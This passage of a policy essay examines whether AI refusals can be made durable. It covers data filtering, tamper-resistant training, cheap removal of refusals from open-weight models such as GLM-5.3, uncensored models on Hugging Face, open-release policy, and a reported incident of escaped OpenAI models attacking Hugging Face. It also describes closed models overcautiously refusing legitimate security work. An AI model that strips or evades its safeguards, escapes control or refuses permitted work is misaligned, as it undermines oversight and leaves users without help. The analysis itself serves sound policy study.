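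The limit of filtering that matters most to the fear of lock-in is that it seems to remove knowledge more reliably than behavioral tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic and other harmful text out of training data did not consistently make models harder to tamper with. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as facts about a virus, because only a small share of documents contain it. A tendency to comply with requests, or to act on certain principles, doesn't depend on particular facts and could emerge from almost any text. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, in which filtering gave lasting results for entire fields of science but not for toxicity or refusal.

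To make a model truly unable to write the novelist's stabbing scene, a developer would have to remove most crime fiction, much journalism and epics such as the *Iliad* from its training data. The model would then be bad at many of the tasks the developer wanted to sell it for. Filtering could more easily remove what a pathologist knew in 1950 about estimating the time of death. But the novelist could paste in a chapter from an old textbook, and the model could probably use it.

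### Whom a durable safeguard would bind

Of the four parts of a model's norms discussed earlier, filtering affects knowledge but has little effect on opinions or manner. But if developers could make refusals survive every affordable kind of tampering, one company's rule about violent fiction would apply to everyone who used its model, including the volunteers who now modify models and the businesses that host them.

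The developer could still relax the rule and release a new version, because it would have the training data and, if it kept one, a copy of the model from before the protective training. The table shows who could change the refusals in each case.

| Type of model | Can users remove the refusals? | Can the developer change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | No | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Open-weight with ordinary safety training | Yes, often cheaply | Only in a new version |
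| Open-weight with durable refusals | Only at great expense | Only in a new version |

If a refusal on an open-weight model were durable, users would therefore be unable to remove it, as with a closed model, and the developer would be unable to correct copies already released. Suppose a developer accidentally taught a model to refuse questions about insulin doses. On a closed model, the company could correct the mistake that afternoon. On today's open-weight models, a hospital could correct its own copy. If the refusal were durable, the hospital would have to wait for a new version, which might never come if the developer had gone out of business.

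Users could still adapt such a model to many purposes. After PATCHER's training, models could still learn mathematics from further fine-tuning about as well as before, so a school that wanted to keep a model's refusals could turn it into a tutor without losing them. The novelist could teach the model her style, her characters and the geography of her invented town, but it would still refuse to write sex scenes.

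How firmly tamper-resistant safeguards would bind people depends on how much it costs to remove them. The TAR paper assumes that nobody will spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, since anyone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards. So even if TAR fully succeeded by that standard, it would only make removal very expensive. If a model cost $100 million to develop and removing its refusals cost 1% of that, or $1 million, volunteers couldn't pay for it, but a company with 100,000 customers could recover the money at $10 each. Durable refusals might therefore leave removal to businesses and governments, which would probably modify popular models for large groups of customers but not for small groups, such as a few crime writers.

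Users could also avoid a durable safeguard by keeping an older model or switching to a developer that left the safeguard out. Nobody can add one to copies that people have already downloaded, so Kimi K2 and GLM-5.3 will stay as easy to modify as they are now, though they will fall behind newer models. Durable safeguards would come close to lock-in by impossibility only if every developer of a good open-weight model adopted them and their models all refused the same things.

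### A weapons filter and a censor's filter

The case for a narrow durable safeguard is strong. Almost nobody needs a chatbot that can help make a virus more infectious, and a single misuse could kill a great many people. Most people who do need such help work in laboratories that could get it under supervision. This safeguard would not impose a contested idea of good behaviour on novelists, and the developer could leave all the model's other refusals as easy to remove as they are today.

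Such a safeguard may be hard to limit to dangerous knowledge. In the research that Casper and colleagues review, filtering had durable effects when it removed a whole scientific field, but not when it removed a niche topic. Developers may therefore have to remove a lot of useful biology to keep out a small amount of dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They did not decide where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and used an existing set of test questions as their target.

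Someone has to draw that line, and the methods will work wherever they draw it. TAR's formula isn't specific to weapons, because L_safety can be any measure of what the developer wants to survive tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues present their switch from weapons knowledge to refusals as evidence of the method's flexibility. A government could define danger as any departure from its account of a massacre and train a model to return to that account after tampering. If the method worked for refusals and opinions, it would protect the government's account just as well as a rule against helping with weapons.

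Tamper-resistant safeguards don't yet work well for either refusals or opinions. Defences for refusals have mostly failed when outsiders tested them, and none of these experiments tried to make an opinion durable. Teaching a model lasting falsehoods also seems difficult. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their models on false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, and found no convincing benefit over filtering the training data alone.

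Filtering training data is the more realistic tool for a censor, because it has worked best so far. The Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied had learned about Tiananmen and could sometimes be made to tell the truth about it. If a developer had successfully filtered the subject out, removing the model's refusals or training it to be honest would recover nothing.

But a weapons filter lasts partly because good replacement text is scarce and expensive. Histories of the Tiananmen protests are cheap and easy to find, at least outside China, so anyone who noticed that a censor had filtered them out could fill the gap by fine-tuning the model on a few shelves of books, or just by pasting an article into the prompt. Filtering is therefore likely to be better at keeping people from rare technical knowledge than from well-documented history.

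That protection depends on somebody noticing the restriction. The novelist notices because the model refuses to write her scene. But a student who asks a filtered model about China in 1989 might get a fluent answer about economic reform, with no refusal to remove and no sign that anything is missing.

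## Could easy removal bring open release to an end?

Tamper-resistant safeguards would let people download a model but not remove its refusals. A government could go further and forbid developers to publish capable weights. If someone can strip the refusals from any published model for a few thousand dollars, safety training does little to prevent misuse after release, and the surest precaution is not to release the weights. Cheap removal, which is premise 2 of the objection, therefore gives governments a reason to impose a ban that could make premise 3, that capable open-weight models are available, false.

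Some American politicians already cite cheap removal as a danger. In a November report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warned that safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could be "stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute". Someone arguing that safety training can't lock in its norms would cite the same figure as good news.

### Alexander's forecast and his advice

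In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that open release will probably end in a ban. He expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking until the damage reaches billions of dollars, when "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He argues that the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but accepts large ones after it, as with the September 11 attacks and COVID.

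He expects biological attacks to follow a similar course. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an early AI-assisted anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He thinks two deaths would be enough to bring a ban, long before anyone could wipe out a town. The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improving so fast, that nobody may attempt a small attack before large ones become possible. But he thinks AI will probably also make attempts more common, and that hacking would alarm people in any case.

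Alexander doesn't want anyone to campaign for the ban he predicts. He thinks an early campaign would fail and would use up goodwill that people worried about AI need to prevent a takeover by superintelligent AI. Hackers give plenty of warning, but such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning could be fatal.

He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point. A downloaded model is the only kind that a user really owns, and owning one could decide whether people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Without open weights, he thinks, the ways to avoid depending on a few companies are fewer and harder. He would therefore give open release a chance, although he would be shocked if it survived.

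Someone could accept the forecast but reject the advice, and campaign for a ban now in the hope of preventing the first attack. Only the forecast is relevant to lock-in. If the forecast is right, the novelist's modified model gives her only a temporary escape from her chatbot's rule against violence, even though Alexander would like her to keep the model.

### What incidents have led to so far

The forecast is hard to test because Alexander doesn't say how serious an incident has to be. In late September and early October, about two months after the industry's open letter that prompted his essay, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committee calls this an early warning. But by early December, the United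 States had responded with a set of proposals, mostly about Chinese models, and no general ban on open weights.

Alexander could reply that the banks were foreign and the damage too small. That may be right, but without a threshold set in advance, his supporters could say the same of any incident that isn't followed by a ban.

The July attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models fits part of his theory better. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had prepared an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. But the attackers were closed models, and Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to investigate, which gave supporters of open release a useful example. So an incident can quickly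 lead to new rules without leading to a ban on open weights.

A kill-switch rule could still end some open releases as a side effect. The bill would require companies to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. If such a rule covered open-weight models, their developers couldn't comply once people had downloaded the weights. The same problem arose over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recalls that this provision started a debate about open-source development, and the governor vetoed SB 1047.

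### Z.ai waits two weeks

Developers could also stop publishing weights even if no law required it. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

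In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai planned to reserve its most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users even after the public release. The company admitted, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out, but it published them anyway.

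Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai therefore chose open release for a model that it thought rivalled Anthropic's restricted one at finding flaws, which is evidence that developers won't voluntarily stop releasing open models soon. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the case "lent both sides credibility".

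The precedent could matter more if delays grow. Two extra weeks add little to a lag of about four months behind the best American models, but a six-month safety review would more than double it.

Developers may be more likely to end open release for commercial reasons than out of caution. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover. It also reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the subsidies stopped, or the developers decided they had won enough customers, they might keep their best models closed even if nobody had misused one.

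### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate became public in July, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance. On July 24, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI, and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

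The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. If only a few companies hold the best models, a failure at any one of them does more damage. The letter also says customers want to avoid becoming "locked into a single provider". This refers to commercial dependence, but a customer who can't switch providers is also bound by that provider's rules.

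Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about criminal misuse, which is unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, because he fears a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

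Whether such a test would end open release depends largely on how it treats removable safeguards. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, so a regulator who tested only the original might pass it, while one who tested the edited version might not. Testing an edited version is more realistic, since anyone can edit an open-weight model. But if the model's abilities are themselves dangerous, it may be unable to pass while remaining open, whereas a closed model with the same abilities could pass because its developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. Mandatory testing could therefore act as a ban on the most capable open-weight models, even if its supporters don't want one.

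Amodei says testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risk, which leaves open the possibility that they can, and he mentions research on training models in separable modules. Alexander is less hopeful about what Anthropic's position implies. He notes that the company supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

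Both sides stand to gain from the policies they favour. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia profits from every extra model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI signed the letter although it too sells mostly closed models, so commercial interest doesn't predict every position.

### What the law says

As of early December 2026, American rules have done little to limit open release. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reports that President Trump's June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*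 (2026).

The guidelines that followed in August exempted American companies' open-weight models altogether, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. But the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

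Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, though most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

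Officials would have to use any such power over an open-weight model before its publication. If they made a mistake about a closed model, they could later allow it or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, they could reverse only a refusal, which gives a cautious official a reason to refuse.

The government may not need a new law either. In June it ordered foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 cut off. If Anthropic had been about to release the model's weights, that order would have amounted to a ban on publishing them, because nobody can limit a file on the open internet to Americans.

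Other proposals favour open release, provided the models are American. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the two House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build an open-weight alternative. A September bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

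These measures wouldn't stop a novelist from running any model she likes at home, but they could limit a large employer to models with a narrower range of norms. If American closed models refused to analyse a federal contractor's attack logs, as they did Hugging Face's, the contractor might have to hope that some American open-weight model could do the work and wouldn't refuse, or else find a modified one.

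### Could one country keep open release alive?

If the United States stopped open release, developers elsewhere could continue, and the best open-weight models now come from China. The July letter warns that restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". A country that stops alone loses customers and influence to countries that continue, and its criminals can still download foreign models.

However, China may also impose limits. Three people told Reuters that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Two of them said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed barring public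 release of the most sensitive frontier models or keeping them within China. After the talks, Z.ai still released GLM-5.3, a leading model, worldwide.

The American and Chinese governments could end most open releases of leading models without cooperating. The American government might act because it fears hackers, and the Chinese government might act to keep its best technology at home. Amodei thinks some cooperation is also possible, since neither country wants AI-designed biological weapons.

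Having developers in several countries does less to protect open release if they would all stop for the same reason. Suppose developers in the United States, China and Europe each have a 50% chance of ending open release within five years. If the three decisions were independent, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three stopped. But if there were a 40% chance of an attack terrible enough to make all three stop, the chance would be at least 40%, even with each region's own chance still at 50%. Alexander's forecast is about shocks of this kind. A halt driven by trade or national rivalry is more likely to leave one source open.

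### How long old weights stay useful

Even a worldwide halt to open release would leave existing weights in circulation. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from American networks, and the House chairs expect Chinese models to be harder to find than that equipment. People can copy, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A government could order websites to delete their copies, but the copy on the novelist's laptop would still work.

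If open releases stopped, the best open model would also fall further behind closed ones. Alexander says the lag has been about six months for years, but it has stayed there because developers keep releasing new open models. If the lag were four months when releases stopped, and closed models kept improving, it would be 16 months after one year and 40 months after three. Forty months before December 2026, the best open-weight model was Llama 2, which hardly anyone would now choose for demanding work.

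The novelist could manage with an old model for longer than most people, since it would write her murder scene as well in ten years as it does today. But if newer closed models can keep track of the plot across a nine-book series and hers can't, she gives up more each year by staying with a model that will write the scene. Premise 1 concerns whether people can remove a norm "at a bearable cost", and after a halt to open release that cost would increase even if editing the weights remained free. Security teams would be affected much sooner, because their tools have to keep up with attackers who may have newer models.

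People can improve old weights to some extent, so Alexander's claim that people with an open-weight model can use it but not improve upon it is too strong. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the company attributes the gains to further training. Others could also train public weights further, as Thomson Reuters did when it adapted a Qwen model for professional work. But this takes money and skilled staff, and it probably can't make up indefinitely for the lack of a new base model.

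Owners of old weights could also train them on answers from newer closed models, a technique called distillation. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. But in Tang and Yen's experiments, student models picked up some of their teacher's caution from ordinary science answers. A volunteer who used distillation to update the novelist's model might therefore bring back some of the norms the novelist had left closed models to escape.

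## Who finally sets the norms a user meets?

Once somebody removes a model's refusals, its developer no longer decides what it refuses to do. The user doesn't necessarily decide either, because several other parties may handle the model before she types anything, and most of them can add their own rules. GLM-5.3 is a useful example because it has been through every stage. Z.ai trained it, other people edited it, Hugging Face hosted some of the edited versions, and the start-up Abliteration now rents one out to businesses.

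### The developer and the modifier

Z.ai chose what GLM-5.3 would refuse, how it would answer contested questions and when to publish the weights. After publication, a developer's remaining tools are mostly legal. It can attach an acceptable use policy, which lists content that users may not generate and fields in which they may not use the model (Stanford CRFM, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024). Such terms are hard to enforce. For example, Meta's open-weight models allegedly ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

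Whoever modifies a model then decides which refusals to remove, whether to train in anything new, and who gets the result. Volunteers usually publish their edited weights. The startup Abliteration doesn't, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Its customers therefore can't change the model further, which puts them in much the same position as ChatGPT's users, except that a more permissive company is in charge. A customer with enough money could start again from Z.ai's public weights, but most people who rent a model do so because they don't want to run one.

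### The site that hosts the files

Modifiers who do publish their models need a host, usually Hugging Face. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Hugging Face can remove any of them and suspend the accounts that uploaded them.

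The most relevant part of its content policy is a security clause, reproduced in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. The clause bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals will probably write malicious code for anyone who asks. It will also write a stabbing scene, and whoever edited the model may have had neither use in mind. Whether the clause covers such a model therefore depends largely on what counts as "designed".

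In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as edited for offensive cyber work. When Stokel-Walker reported on the case in November, the site still hosted another edited GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. The site also still hosted a version from someone else. Its makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

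One explanation is that Hugging Face judges a model by its label. Two edited copies of GLM-5.3 may behave almost identically, and the clearest difference between the deleted model and its uploader's surviving one was the name. But the version that advertised its ransomware tests had an equally incriminating description, so the company may act on whichever cases come to its attention. One removal isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

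Judging a tool by its label makes some sense. GitHub, where programmers share the tools for removing refusals, openly considers how a project is marketed when deciding whether an AI tool breaks its rules on sexual abuse and extremist material. For security research, GitHub allows material that could help attackers as well as defenders, and assumes good intentions. An advertisement is evidence of what a tool is for, and it attracts the people the host is worried about. But an uploader can get around a rule based on marketing by choosing a duller name.

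Hugging Face has a stricter test for some other harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' index describes this as a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. The test depends on what other people could do with the model, regardless of its maker's purpose. Most uploaders of models without refusals would struggle to meet it. The two such models that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with most or all of its requests for help with terrorism. If Hugging Face applied the same test to hacking, and to uploaders everywhere, it would probably have to delete a large share of those 6,500 models.

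The company could do that without changing its policy. Another clause lets it moderate content outside the listed categories case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria and doesn't require the company to give notice. Modified models therefore remain on the site largely at the company's discretion.

Hugging Face also has options short of deletion. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or requiring people to request access. Reporting a model opens a public discussion where the uploader can reply, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Lower visibility could matter nearly as much as deletion for someone like the novelist, who will probably take whichever modified model she sees first. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also mentions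 automatic scanning. This is less relevant because it checks a model's files for malicious code, not whether the model will write such code on request.

The effect of a host's decision depends on the other hosts. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people after payment processors put pressure on it. The processors had thus set a norm for the site, although they had neither made nor hosted any of the models. The norm held there, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised to save the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

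Moving the files would be harder if Hugging Face imposed the ban, because it is so much larger than its rivals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everybody is a further step. The same distinction applies to people with harmless purposes. A ban on Hugging Face would hardly inconvenience someone who can edit a model, but the novelist might never find one that has already been edited.

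### Nvidia buys the host

Nvidia may soon make that decision. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. According to DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue said the goal was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia. Neither promise settles whether modified models will stay on the site. A site can be neutral between Nvidia's chips and a rival's, or between American and Chinese developers, and still delete every model tagged "uncensored".

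The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department is concerned about competition, particularly whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. But a company that controls where people get their models also has a lot of influence over which norms they can choose.

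It isn't clear which way Nvidia would use that influence. It sells the chips that models run on, so it has little commercial reason to remove popular models. But it needs American export licences to sell advanced chips in China, so the US government can put pressure on Nvidia in a way it couldn't with Hugging Face. Some politicians are already paying attention to modified models. In April, members of the House attended a demonstration of them, and one, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available they were, WNYC reports.

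### The service and the business built on it

Most people who use an edited GLM-5.3 through Abliteration may never deal with the company itself, because its customers are mainly businesses that build the model into their own products. The company also sells a system, described in *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that checks each request against rules the business has written. The system can allow, refuse or rewrite the request, remove private details from it, or pass it to somebody for review.

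The company's examples show how much this leaves to the business. The system allows a security team's request for attack code because it matches the team's policy, but refuses a request for help with harassing a coworker. In a customer-service product, a customer types, "I'll sue you if you don't refund me right now!" and the system softens the tone before the message reaches the model. The business might have good reasons for that, but the customer may have meant the threat, and nothing in the example suggests she learns that her message was changed.

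Suppose a publisher builds an editing tool for its authors this way, and our novelist uses it. Z.ai's refusals are gone, and Abliteration's few rules don't affect her scene. But the publisher also sells to schools, so it has told the system to refuse detailed violence, and the tool stops the scene at the bedroom door as her old chatbot did. She doesn't have the weights, so she can't edit the model, and the publisher controls the rule.

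A request gets an answer only if every party with control over the answer allows it. Removing the developer's refusals removes one veto and leaves the others. It can also make later rules easier to write, since a business can start with a model that refuses almost nothing and add exactly the refusals it wants.

Having a nearer decision-maker has advantages. A publisher knows its authors better than a laboratory in Beijing does, and may realise that crime writers need to depict violence. A hospital can have patients' names removed before a model processes their records. A novelist may find it easier to persuade an editor she knows than a company that has never heard of her. But she still doesn't make the decision herself unless she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, with no service or business in between. Even then, she starts with whatever the developer and the modifier left in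 the weights.

### What the state can require

A government can put duties on any of these parties, and its choice affects whose norms survive. The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the developer. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor how the models are used afterwards. That makes sense for many risks, but it does little to stop others from removing a model's refusals later.

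The Act can also treat a modifier as a provider. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. The new provider has to document only the modification. The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

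Hardly anyone who removes refusals will come near that threshold. Suppose a leading model was trained on 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is at the low end of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.4 million. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

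The test measures how much computing somebody used, which is a poor guide to how much a model's norms have changed. Removing nearly all of a model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold, and so would training it on a few dozen examples of a government's official history. But the Commission can reasonably defend the threshold, because a low one would also cover hospitals and schools that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and hundreds of hobbyists who have each published a single edited model. Few of them could cope with the paperwork, and a regulator would have trouble finding the hobbyists.

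Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, would spread the duties more widely. In July 2026 he proposed that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none at all, may be appropriate. He knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test. Hadley also wants developers to test separately whether a model will help terrorists and how much its help would add to what they could find by searching, because a model that agrees to help but gives useless answers poses a different problem from one that refuses.

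Hadley's other main proposal is to extend obligations along the supply chain to hosting sites and companies that run models for others. Those companies would make proportionate checks on customers who use modified models at scale. Hadley considers open release very valuable and isn't trying to end it. He would rather have developers make refusals tamper-resistant, though he says none has convincingly shown how.

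Duties on hosts and services are easier to enforce than duties on modifiers, because hosts and services are fewer and have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. For the same reason, these duties would give hosts and services more control over everyone else's norms. A host that faces a fine for leaving up a dangerous model, but no penalty for deleting a harmless one, will delete models when in doubt. A moderator could remove the novelist's modified model because there was no time to work out whether it was meant for hackers. Checks on large commercial customers carry less of this risk, since the model would stay available and people who run it at home wouldn't be involved.

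### Should users choose for themselves?

Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) argues that users should set the norms. He cites disagreement between cultures and political groups, and also appeals to ownership. His toaster, car and knife do what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model on his own computer should decide whether to answer him. He adds that anyone who wants to build a model with different norms needs to start from one without the old ones.

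Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automates removal, takes a similar view. He calls safety training "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, a modified model has no purpose of its own, and responsibility lies with whoever asks the question. But Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made such tools possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

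Many people affected by a modified model never chose it. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and some owners took their sites offline while they made repairs. Wright points out that Abliteration launched its cheaper unrestricted model that same week. The site owners had no say in what that model would refuse, whether or not anyone used it against their sites. Lin and colleagues describe criminals building malicious services on uncensored models, and the victims of those services have no say either.

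The models of real people that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are a clearer case, since the harm comes from what the user wants. A woman whose face appears in somebody's pornography has not agreed to it, and she may not know the model exists. AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms, calls Hugging Face an "under-scrutinized vector" for such images. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent the policy's central value, including consent to how other people represent someone's identity. Yet the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

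Hartford's best reply is that the law already deals with people who misuse tools. We punish stabbings without requiring knives to have a device that checks how they will be used. But punishment works less well when the person responsible is anonymous and abroad, or when one person can harm thousands before anyone notices. We also don't rely on punishment alone for every tool, since most countries restrict who can buy explosives. So ownership is a strong argument for letting the novelist write her stabbing scene, which hurts nobody, but a much weaker one for removing every refusal from every model.

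### Norms from a public process

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from the same disagreement as Hartford but reaches a different conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that even someone who was sure of the true moral theory shouldn't simply build it into AI, because doing so would impose its values on people who reasonably reject it. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

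Gabriel considers several ways to find these norms. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, perhaps including basic human rights. Another is to use John Rawls' veil of ignorance and consider which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A third is to combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

These methods could give the novelist different answers. Nearly every tradition condemns helping someone to poison a neighbour, but traditions don't agree about descriptions of murder in novels, so a search for shared values would probably produce no rule against her scene. Behind the veil of ignorance, people wouldn't know whether they would be novelists, readers or victims of crime, so they would have good reason to restrict help with real violence but little reason to restrict fiction. A vote is riskier for her, because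 a majority that dislikes graphic violence in novels could ban her scene for everybody.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relationship between an AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring any of them too much at the others' expense. One that always obeys its user may be misaligned because of the harm it does to other people, and one that refuses harmless requests to protect its developer's reputation is also misaligned. This account extends easily to the hosts and businesses between developer and user, whose interests can also crowd out the user's.

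Supporters of user choice can reasonably ask whose public process would set the norms. People use GLM-5.3 in countries that agree on very little. A government can also call its own orders the will of the public, and the official line on Taiwan in DeepSeek's R1 came from a state's rules rather than the company's own preferences. Gabriel could reply that a process isn't fair if the people subject to it can't challenge the result. But somebody still has to judge whether a process was fair, and meanwhile people living under a bad one are better off if they can remove its norms. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* similarly argues that openness lets many people develop AI that reflects their own needs and values, but concedes that it brings "less risk control".

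The best reply to Hartford is that individual users seldom get the choice he wants for them. When nobody sets norms through a public process, the decision falls to Hugging Face's moderators, Abliteration's business customers or a payment processor. None of them has to consult the novelist or the woman whose face is in the images, or explain the decision to either.

Both sides are right about different norms. If a model's answer can seriously hurt someone other than the user, that person has a claim to be heard, and only a public process, among these arrangements, could give them a hearing. I see no comparable claim against letting the user choose for herself when the answer affects only her and her willing readers.

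Security work falls between the two, because the same answer can help Hugging Face read an attacker's log and help the next attacker. A public process would have to decide how much of each kind of help to allow.

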